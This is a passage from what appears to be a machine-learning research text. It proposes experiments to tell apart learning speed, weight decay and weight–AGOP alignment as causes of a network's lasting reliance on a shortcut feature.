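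At regular intervals, one would measure accuracy on the minority and the correlation between the weight Gram matrix and the AGOP, again with random eigenvectors as a control. Networks should be compared at equal training loss, because weight decay and initialization also change how fast they train.

If differences in learning speed cause the initial preference for the shortcut, the network should still learn the shortcut first without weight decay. If regularization sustains the reliance, stronger weight decay should lower minority accuracy at the end of training. The AGOP explanation is harder to test this way because any network that uses x₃ will have a large AGOP entry for x₃. It would be more informative to test whether a high correlation early in training predicts later reliance on the shortcut among networks that relied on it equally at that point.

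Even then, something else could cause both. Adding Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala's gradient-normalizing rule would help, because it raises the correlation without changing the data or the weight decay. If it made the shortcut last longer too, the alignment between weights and AGOP would be a plausible cause, although the rule also changes how fast the layers learn relative to each other.
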